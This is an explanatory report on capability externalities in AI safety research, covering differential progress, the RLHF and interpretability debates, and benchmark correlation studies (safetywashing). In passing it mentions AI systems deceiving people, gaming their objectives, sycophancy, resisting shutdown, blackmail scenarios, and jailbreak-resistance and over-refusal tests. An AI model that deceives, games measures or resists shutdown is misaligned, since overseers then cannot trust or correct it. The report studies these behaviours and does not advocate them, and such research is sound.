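# Capability externalities: judging AI safety research by its side effects on capability

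## What a capability externality is and why safety researchers worry about it

A capability externality is a gain in an AI system's general abilities that comes as a side effect of research meant to make it safe. For example, suppose a language model answers 100 factual questions and gets 40 wrong. One way to make it more truthful is to teach it the correct answers to 20 of those 40. Another is to train it to answer "I don't know" to 20 of them instead of guessing. Both methods reduce the false answers from 40 to 20, so they would get the same score on a test that counts false answers. But only the first adds to the model's knowledge, which will also help it with other tasks that require facts, including ones where no safety researcher wanted it to improve.

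The numbers here are imaginary, but the distinction comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which splits truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty (asserting only what the model itself represents as true). Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that raising accuracy clearly advances general capability, so researchers who want a clear safety gain would do better to work on calibration and honesty.

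Economists use "externality" for a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The term fits safety research reasonably well, because a researcher who decides to publish a method gets credit for the safety result, while any effect the method has on the pace of AI development falls on everyone else.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments. They say "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical proof that no learning method beats the others across every task that one could define. A safety metric is a number that stands in for a safety goal, such as how reliably a system flags inputs unlike anything it met in training (anomaly detection) or how often it stays correct when an adversary tampers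 with the input (adversarial robustness).

A graph can show general capability on one axis and the safety metric on the other. Compared with a baseline model A, model B scores higher on safety and the same on capability, while model C scores higher on both. The added capability in model C is the externality. Model C's builder can truthfully report a better safety score, but it is unclear whether the model makes anyone safer, because added capability has mixed effects of its own.

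### Why capability cuts both ways

Some of those effects are good. An agent with a better internal model of the world is less likely to cause harm it did not foresee, and one that plans further ahead may take more care to avoid irreversible actions. Techniques that engineers built to raise performance have also raised safety scores for robustness and monitoring. Hendrycks and Mazeika give two examples: pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, and self-supervised learning, in which it learns from unlabelled data.

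The same abilities serve bad ends equally well. A better model of the world also makes an agent more able to act destructively, or more useful to someone who directs it maliciously. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities*, from AI Safety Book, gives the example of a language model whose improved reasoning helps it avoid harmful answers and might also help it deceive people. A stronger optimiser may get better at gaming the measure its designers gave it. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on an old distinction in ethics between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent can be knowledgeable, rigorous and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

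Not everyone accepts that safety and capability research can be separated in practice. In January 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that capability and alignment research are "almost the same thing", according to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. (Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) He said that progress on capabilities had helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and that progress on safety had helped make them more capable.

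A critic answered him in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The critic wrote that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so reaching strong ones sooner doesn't make the strong ones less dangerous. The critic made an exception for accidents. A smarter system is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading the strategic situation, so faster progress looks good for those risks, but the critic thought they were a small part of the potential harm.

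Altman may well be right about the record without having answered this point. If some safety comes automatically with capability, it would have come without any safety researcher's help. Safety researchers can only add safety beyond that default, and Hendrycks and Mazeika ask that safety research improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway. This is usually called differential progress. The worry about externalities is then mostly about time. Safety problems take time to solve, and a researcher who brings powerful systems closer while working on one problem leaves less time for the rest.

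### Where the idea comes from

The word "differential" goes back to a 2002 paper on human extinction scenarios, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for what he called differential technological development. He thought people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential but can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should speed up the protective ones and slow down the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite that paper where they write that safety researchers can "differentially" improve safety.

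They also changed the idea when they borrowed it. Bostrom's advice works best where the protective technology and the dangerous one are separate, as a vaccine is separate from a pathogen. In machine learning, a single result is often both protective and dangerous, so the comparison has to be between the two effects of one piece of research rather than between two technologies.

Hendrycks and a co-author made that move in 2022 in a series of posts on an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. Its three pillars were minimising capability externalities, borrowing the working habits of mainstream machine learning, and paying attention to the organisations and incentives around the technology. They included the first because they wanted many more machine learning researchers to take up safety. If the recruits' work also advanced capabilities, enlarging the field would hasten the systems that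 safety researchers worried about. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, from the same year, turned the principle into a procedure, with a two-step measurement and a form, the x-risk sheet, for authors to fill in.

Later work mostly extended the idea. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) moved from single methods to the benchmarks used to score them, and examined how those benchmarks relate to general knowledge and reasoning. AI Safety Book now presents the idea to students as settled advice, telling them to pay attention to the capability externalities of their research and to aim to speed up safety more than capabilities. Hendrycks contributed to the posts, the 2022 paper and the 2024 paper, so the number of documents that endorse the criterion is weaker evidence of wide agreement than it might seem.

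### Three things people mean by "capability"

Much of the disagreement over externalities arises because people use the word "capability" in at least three senses. It can mean general ability, as defined above, or commercial value, which is whatever makes a system more worth buying or deploying. It can also mean a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a toxic compound.

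A system's general ability, dangerous skills and commercial value can differ widely. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that machine learning for drug discovery has pushed forward the boundaries of chemical weapons. Such a system has a dangerous skill and some commercial value but may have almost no general ability. A defence against tampered images may make customers much more willing to install a vision system without improving its ordinary accuracy.

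Hendrycks counts only gains in general ability, so by his definition many areas of safety research do not count as having capability externalities. In the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a defender of his position listed most adversarial robustness research, anomaly detection, transparency, the detection of trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) and honesty research so far. The critic disagreed, most strongly about honesty, arguing that companies hold back from deploying systems that confidently state falsehoods, so a method that fixes this would be very valuable to them. The critic also argued that unreliability is a major obstacle to many applications, so any work that made practical systems more robust would make them more valuable.

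The defender replied that making a product more valuable is different from making a model more generally capable. Safe systems do sell better, which could in principle speed up the development of dangerous ones, but by very little compared with direct work on capabilities. A rule strict enough to forbid every indirect contribution to capabilities would also forbid talking about the risks of AI, since that draws attention to the field, which brings in investment.

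The two were partly arguing about different things. Honesty research can leave general ability unchanged and still raise the value of products. Their remaining disagreement is about how much extra revenue speeds up general progress, a factual question that neither side settled. The critic complained that people in the safety community slide into calling anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term a capability, and that the argument against externalities is weakest when they do. The critic was not recommending this as the right definition.

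An even broader definition makes the criterion unworkable. *When is AI safety research harmful* considers a definition of capability that includes doing what the person in charge of the system wants. That person presumably doesn't want catastrophes, so under this definition every real improvement in safety also improves capability, and researchers who tried to avoid capability gains would have to avoid safety gains too. From here on, this report uses "general capabilities" to mean general ability, which is the narrowest workable sense and the easiest to measure.

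### RLHF and mechanistic interpretability

Two lines of research come up often in arguments about externalities. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with people comparing a model's outputs and marking which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the second.

RLHF is meant, as a safety method, to bring a model closer to what people want. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that much of what people want from a model is competence. Users who rate summaries, answers and code prefer smarter models, so training on their ratings can amount to making the model more generally intelligent, even when its developers call the ratings "human values". Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling values that have less to do with task performance, such as friendship, knowledge and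 the moral factors that philosophers study. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, has been less worried. In a passage quoted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, he wrote that one should expect incidental progress from safety research to be a small part of total capability progress. Conjecture disagrees and classes his reasoning among "dangerous" arguments.

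Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gives sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis as examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that represents the first network's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Circuit analysis traces which parts of the network work together to produce a given behaviour.

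The defender in the 2023 exchange had listed transparency among the safe areas. The defender could not name a state-of-the-art model that was more accurate because of interpretability research, and thought the field had had no measurable effect on performance. The critic thought interpretability's externalities were often well above zero, and most likely where the work really explains what a model is doing, since people who understand a model are better able to improve it.

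### Three versions of the criterion

Judging safety research by its capability externalities can also mean applying any of at least three rules. The strictest is that researchers should avoid general capability gains altogether. A milder rule is that a method should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, raising safety by more than the capability gain alone would. The third is that a capability gain is acceptable whenever the safety gain outweighs the harm from faster progress.

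Hendrycks and Mazeika propose the balance rule and recommend the avoidance rule to anyone who wants to be more cautious. They see little need for safety researchers to advance capabilities, since the rest of the field already does and plenty of safety problems can be studied without doing so. The defender in the forum exchange combined the two rules, treating balance as the underlying goal but a poor guide to daily decisions, because researchers are uncertain, compete with one another and have strong incentives to find reasons for building more powerful models. The defender argued that aiming for no externality at all leaves researchers less room for self-deception. The critic rejected avoidance as a policy and favoured the third rule, with an explicit statement of how much lost time a given amount of safety progress is worth.

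The avoidance rule and the balance rule can give different results for the same method. Suppose that ordinary models score one point higher on a safety test for each extra point they score on a test of general ability, and that a new training method adds 2 points of general ability and 6 points of safety. The method fails the avoidance rule because it increases general ability. It passes the balance rule because a 2-point gain in general ability would normally come with only 2 points of safety, so the other 4 are differential progress.

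To apply the third rule, an assessor must also estimate how much sooner the extra ability will bring dangerous systems and how many points of safety that time is worth. If it brings them one month sooner, an assessor who values a month at 2 points will approve the method and one who values it at 10 will reject it, whether they count all 6 safety points or only the 4.

A rival method that gains 1 point of safety and no general ability would pass all three rules. But the assessor who counts a month as equal to 2 points should prefer the first method, even though it fails the avoidance rule.

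## Measuring one method's effect on safety and on capability

To apply any of these rules to a real method, researchers have to measure the method's effects on a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose two measurements. The first is how much the method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy on images that an adversary has tampered with. The second is whether anyone could use the method to raise general capability. No test measures general capability directly, so researchers use a correlate, meaning a score that tends to rise and fall with it. The suggested correlates include accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the reward an agent earns in Atari video games. Researchers can then use both results to check their method against the balance rule or, if they are more cautious, the avoidance rule.

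Comparing one model before and after applying the method is not enough for the second step. Many methods have adjustable settings, and a team may report one that leaves accuracy flat when another would have raised it.

### Models A, B and C, and the trend line

In the graph of models A, B and C, B is safer than A at the same capability, while C is both safer and more capable than A. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that C does not improve the balance between safety and capability. The positions of A and C alone can't establish this, because it depends on how safe a model with C's capability would normally be.

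Their plot of anomaly detection compares the ImageNet accuracy of various image classifiers with how well they flag unfamiliar inputs. A common measure of anomaly detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Ordinary models with higher accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better, so the points lie around a rising line. If a method raises a model's accuracy and moves it up along this line, its anomaly detection improves only as much as one would expect from its higher accuracy. The plot also shows that researchers can improve anomaly detection without much change in accuracy, which puts a model above the line.

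In a post from the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that extending the trend line to 100% accuracy would not come close to solving anomaly detection, which suggests that capability gains alone will not be enough. Some capability methods make anomaly detection worse. Their example is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented. Suppose that, among ordinary classifiers, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with an extra half point of AUROC. A baseline model has 76% accuracy and 80% AUROC. Three teams each raise the AUROC to 84%. The first computes a better anomaly score from the same frozen model, the second trains a bigger model, and the third trains the model to resist tampered images.

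| Invented method | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC | Change the line predicts | Gain beyond the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better score, frozen model | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Bigger model | +8 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Training against tampering | −4 | +4 | −2 | +6 |

The last column is the change in safety minus the slope of the line times the change in capability. For the bigger model that is 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. All three teams could truthfully report a 4-point safety gain, but the bigger model's gain is only what its extra accuracy would have brought anyway. This conclusion depends on the slope. If the true slope were 0.3, the bigger model would be 1.6 points above the line. Estimating the slope well requires scores from many models, such as those Ren and colleagues collected for *Safetywashing*.

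Training against tampering has the best result in the last column, but it lowers accuracy by 4 points, so a developer might never use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognise this problem elsewhere in their paper and urge researchers to reduce the drawbacks of safety features so that designers will include them. They also use the term "safety-capabilities ratio" loosely. A literal ratio is undefined for the frozen model, whose capability change is zero, and it can rank a trivial safety gain with almost no side effect above a large gain with a small side effect.

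According to Hendrycks, most anomaly detection research tries to get better anomaly scores from a fixed model, so its design almost guarantees that capability stays the same. Training vision models on adversarial images sharply lowers their accuracy on ordinary ones. In text, however, adversarial examples written by people seem to raise general capability, while automatically generated ones do little for it. Adversarial robustness research can therefore lower capability in vision and raise it in text, so judging a whole research area can't replace measuring the effect of a particular method.

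The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where Hendrycks works, has a policy of avoiding gains like the bigger model's. Its *AI Safety Research* states that it does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's underlying general capabilities.

### Splitting a mixed goal into parts

Some safety goals are partly capabilities. Truthfulness is the standard example, since it combines accuracy, which is a capability, with calibration and honesty. Researchers who want to improve only calibration or honesty need a metric that excludes accuracy, but some popular metrics include it.

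Hendrycks gives the Brier score as an example. It is the average squared gap between the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, so lower is better. A model that is 60% confident in each of its answers and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A second model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.09. The improvement comes entirely from higher accuracy. Expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, is zero for both models. Hendrycks therefore advises safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main summary of calibration.

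Honesty is harder to isolate because a false answer may be either a mistake or a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking a model about the same fact in different ways. The first prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. Neutral prompts then ask about the fact several times, and the researchers treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. The answer to the first prompt counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. A false belief counts as an inaccuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every prompt is inaccurate but honest.

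Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%). They then tried two ways of making Llama 2 models more honest. Instructing the models to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger. Training the models' internal activity to resemble what an honesty prompt produces raised it by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger. The benchmark scores accuracy separately from honesty, so researchers can check whether such a method also changed what the model knows.

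The separation isn't perfect. The benchmark doesn't count an evasive answer as a lie, so a method could improve the honesty score by making a model evasive. It also doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, which happens more often with smaller models. This may explain some of the negative correlation between honesty scores and computation. Hendrycks also worries that lie detection could have capability externalities, since it might uncover knowledge hidden in a model and let developers draw more advanced abilities from it.

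Users' task preferences are similarly mixed, because raters reward competence along with everything else they like. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that builders of search, advertising, recommendation and translation systems already use human feedback to improve their products. This is a good reason to expect training on task preferences to increase capability, but it is an argument about what raters want, and Hendrycks and Mazeika don't report a measured gain.

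Their alternative is to model moral considerations, which also needs care. A moral theory that judges actions by their consequences requires predictions, so a researcher could end up building a better general predictor to apply it. Hendrycks recommends using the predictive ability models already have instead.

### What recent safety papers report

Several safety papers from 2025 and 2026 report capability scores alongside safety scores, but mostly to measure how much their methods reduced capability. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the loss to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, and lists remedies such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training.

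Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much capability safety training removes from models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They tried this with two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each request with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains longer reasoning. They measured capability by average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and safety by how many of 1,000 harmful questions drew a harmful answer.

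| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal reduced harm by 59.6 points and SafeChain by 29.6, but DirectRefusal also lowered reasoning by 30.9 points, compared with 7.1 for SafeChain. Reasoning training had made the model both more capable and more harmful, the opposite of the trend for anomaly detection, so a loss of reasoning would be expected to reduce harm by itself. A line through the first two rows rises by about 1.9 points of harm for each point of reasoning. On that line, DirectRefusal's loss of reasoning would remove about 59.7 points of harm, which accounts for its entire reduction. SafeChain's loss would remove about 14 points, less than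 half of its reduction. By this measure, only SafeChain made differential progress.

A trend line drawn through two models is unreliable, though, and DirectRefusal's result lies outside the range they cover. A second reasoning model, built on the same base model, allows a cleaner comparison. Huang and colleagues found that DirectRefusal cut this model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 55.6% to 40.4%, the same as the base model's score. After DirectRefusal, the model gave harmful answers to 6.3% of the questions in the safety test, against 16.7% for the base model. That is about 10 percentage points fewer harmful answers at equal capability on GPQA.

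SafeChain had earlier reported that its dataset could improve reasoning on some tests as well as safety. Huang and colleagues contradict this, since s1.1-32B lost accuracy on all three tests. The earlier report counted better reasoning as a point in the dataset's favour, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika would count it as an externality. Huang and colleagues also quote DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model, which describes a training stage for helpfulness and harmlessness that also aims to refine reasoning.

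The definition of the tax can hide such gains. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance caused by safety training, or zero if performance stays level or rises. A method that raises the reasoning score by 10 points therefore has the same tax as one that leaves it unchanged. Researchers could avoid this by reporting the change with its sign.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) use a similar one-sided check in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested each retrained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay wholly below the original model's. A method would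 pass if it raised all three scores, or if its losses were too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may also harm abilities they didn't measure.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed a model's original training data instead. They trained language models from scratch on data that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. They wrote the questions to be answerable without advanced abilities, which helps keep capability from affecting the safety score. Average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points. This looks like a large safety gain with no sign of a capability externality. However, the error bars on the misalignment results come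 from varying the prompts, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs on the same data.

### What a before-and-after comparison misses

The choice of capability test can change the measured side effect considerably. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score by about 4 points on MATH500 and 10 points on AIME24, both mathematics tests. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so a 10-point drop is three questions. An author who wants to report a small side effect can usually find a test that shows one.

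Easy tests can hide capability gains. Before its safety training, s1.1-32B already scored 91.6% on MATH500, so a method could have raised its score by at most 8.4 points, even if it greatly improved the model's reasoning. A benchmark this close to its ceiling is almost useless for detecting a capability externality, though it can still detect a safety tax, because scores have plenty of room to fall. To show that a method adds no capability, researchers need tests that leave the model plenty of room to improve and have enough questions to rule out a gain that would matter.

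Even a perfect test of the model would not measure what other people do with the idea. Chen and colleagues built agents that read the literature, propose a training method, run it and try to raise a score. Other developers might use similar agents to raise scores on reasoning benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues note that feedback on capability is easier to obtain than feedback on alignment. If this sped up capability research, the effect would not appear in the mathematics score of a small model that the agents had retrained to be less sycophantic.

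Some safety research produces no model to test. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer their procedure to empirical researchers, and it cannot be applied to a proof about when an agent would resist being switched off. A new benchmark is also hard to assess this way, because publishing it changes no model, although developers may later train models to do well on it. If such a paper gives no capability result, nobody has measured the effect, and a missing measurement is much weaker evidence of a negligible effect than a measurement close to zero.

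## Correlating safety benchmarks with general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues collected scores from dozens of models on a wide range of safety benchmarks to find out which scores a developer could improve just by building a more capable model. On those benchmarks, a developer can present a capability gain as a safety gain. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They give each benchmark a single number, its capabilities correlation.

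### From a table of scores to one number

The calculation starts with a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. Because some benchmarks are much harder than others, they standardised each column by subtracting its mean from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score z of 1.5 means a model scored 1.5 standard deviations above the benchmark's mean.

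They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This sum measures capability because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the biggest difference between models is that some are better at nearly everything. The mathematics alone does not guarantee this. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant.

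The last step is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Ren and colleagues rank the models by capabilities score and again by safety score, reversing some safety scores so that higher always means safer. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then (without ties)

capabilities correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In this invented example, five models take two capability tests, plus a truthfulness test and a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

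| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.35 | 42 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 0.35 | 48 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 55 | 70 |

With only two capability tests, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model B is half a standard deviation below average in mathematics and average in knowledge, so its capabilities score is 0.71 × (−0.5) + 0.71 × 0 = −0.35. The models rank A, B, D, C, E from least to most capable. The truthfulness ranking swaps only B and D, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 90%. For jailbreak resistance, the sum is 26 and the correlation is −30%.

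A developer who replaced model A with model E could announce a 25-point gain in truthfulness without doing any safety work. The correlation doesn't show the size of that gain, because it uses only ranks. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, and consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

### Results for open models of 2023 and 2024

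The models were mostly well-known open ones of the time, such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons. When they added GPT-4o to a version of the capability ranking, it ranked clearly above all the others. Their correlations therefore describe models that were behind the frontier even then and are now several generations old.

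| Area | High correlation | Low or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Social bias | BBQ, clear questions 76.8% | BBQ, ambiguous questions −37.3%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, Discrim-Eval 33.2% |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 81.2% | |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA 77.7%, QuALITY 88.8% | |
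| Calibration | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
| Adversarial text | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5% | Three kinds of jailbreak, −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Weapons-related knowledge | | WMDP −81.1% to −87.5% |

The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rather than with the capabilities score. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. GPQA is in the table because oversight researchers run experiments on it, though other researchers use it as an ordinary test of scientific ability.

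In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and in MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions. Both are meant to measure how well a model serves human preferences. Their high correlations with general capability fit Hendrycks and Mazeika's objection to RLHF, that people prefer competent models. The correlations don't show how much capability RLHF itself adds, because they compare finished models that differ in size, data and much else.

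Ren and colleagues give two reference points for a high correlation. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%, and pairs of their capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average. They call anything below 40% low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability.

The 67.5% threshold is a little too low, because it comes from correlating single benchmarks with each other, while the safety correlations are between a benchmark and a combined score, which is less noisy. The 12 capability benchmarks correlate with the combined score at about 83% on average, partly because each contributes to it. MT-Bench and TruthfulQA still come close to 83%. Chatbot Arena is well below that, but its correlation is about the same as that of MATH (61.5%), a set of competition mathematics problems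 that clearly doesn't test safety.

The 40% cutoff is also less sharp than it looks. With 26 models, a correlation of 33% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6% to 64% by the usual approximation. Eight of the 26 are versions of Qwen 1.5, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Ren and colleagues class WMDP as not prone to safetywashing because more capable models know more about weapons and score worse. A developer therefore can't pass off a capability gain as an improvement on WMDP. But the benchmark's correlation with capability is −87.5%, which makes it as closely tied to capability as QuALITY is, in the opposite direction. The easiest way to get a good score is to make the model know less, so researchers who use WMDP need to check what else their method has removed.

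### Guessing the correlation in advance

Ren and colleagues concluded that it is hard to predict which benchmarks will be independent of capability. For most safety areas, they list the usual arguments for and against working on the area, then report the measured correlations, which often fit neither side well. For example, AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and misleading sentences to GLUE, an older set of language tasks. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for GLUE, although one might expect the additions to make it test something other than ability. Jailbreak benchmarks also use adversarial text, but their correlations were negative. Even within one benchmark, BBQ, the correlations for the two kinds of question differ by 114 points.

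They suggest one pattern. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, rise with capability, while scores on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which look at how a model tends to behave, do not. They warn readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring. But their evidence that these correlations are unpredictable is weaker than the warning suggests, because it consists of opposing arguments that both sound plausible rather than forecasts that researchers got wrong.

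Some correlations also differ between base and chat models, so base-model results can be a poor guide to chat-model results. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. For CrowS-Pairs, a bias test, the correlation was −31.6% among base models and 28.5% among chat models.

### Repeats on newer models

The idea of a single capabilities score has held up. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first principal component explains 79.4% of the variance in benchmark scores across a recent set of frontier models. The correlations between individual safety benchmarks and general capability have held up less consistently.

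Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They compared the rankings that each pair of benchmarks produced, rather than computing a capabilities score. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that many safety benchmarks overlap with capability. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own area, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlations were negative. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were clearer exceptions to this overlap. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

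The result for bias partly conflicts with *Safetywashing*, where most bias benchmarks had low correlations. BBQ accounts for some of the difference. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ follows reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting BBQ's clear questions as a safety measure, although the creators of BBQ had included them only for comparison.

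Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to rank models similarly, and that format predicted the similarity of two rankings better than subject did. All 12 capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* are scored against an answer key, while jailbreak tests are scored by judging free text. This difference may be part of why jailbreak resistance doesn't correlate more strongly with capability. It can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench is also scored by judging free text and had a 78.7% correlation with capability.

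Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of what agents did as safe or unsafe. The official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 76%, while specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels correctly, correlated at only 16% on the same answers.

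The set of models made an even bigger difference. Wang and colleagues found an 85% correlation between specificity and MMLU on the first nine models they tried, but the correlation fell to 16% once they had twenty. In another test, which measured how often models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, the correlation with capability was −44% on 21 models and −16% on 40. They could not rule out chance as the cause of the second change.

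*PropensityBench* (2025) scores how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It reports a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general ability, which it measures by Chatbot Arena rating. Ren and colleagues had treated that rating as an alignment benchmark. Researchers who disagree about whether a test measures safety or capability can compute quite different correlations from the same scores.

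Together with the older results, this is decent evidence that many safety benchmarks still correlate with general capability and some don't. But it gives little reason to assume that any particular percentage from 2024 holds for 2026 models.

### A benchmark's correlation and a method's side effect

A capabilities correlation describes how a benchmark behaves across many models, so a researcher can improve one model's score on a highly correlated benchmark without making that model more capable. The clearest example is the Brier score, which mostly follows accuracy across models and therefore has a correlation of 95.5%, one of the highest in the study. If a researcher scales down an overconfident model's confidence until it matches how often the model is right, the Brier score improves but every answer stays the same.

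Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. They still prefer benchmarks designed to separate calibration from capability, because they expect researchers to gradually stop following informal rules about holding the model constant. Early research on corrupted images used safety metrics that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted to metrics that did not. Once a correlated benchmark becomes popular, developers will feel pressure to raise their scores by the easiest route. This is a sensible reason to design better benchmarks, but it is not evidence against a paper whose authors held the model constant.

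The opposite mistake is also possible. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked on sycophancy, among other failures. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −66.8% between resistance to sycophancy and general capability, so the work looks very safe by that measure. But a sycophancy test's correlation with capability can't show whether other developers could use similar agents to raise reasoning scores.

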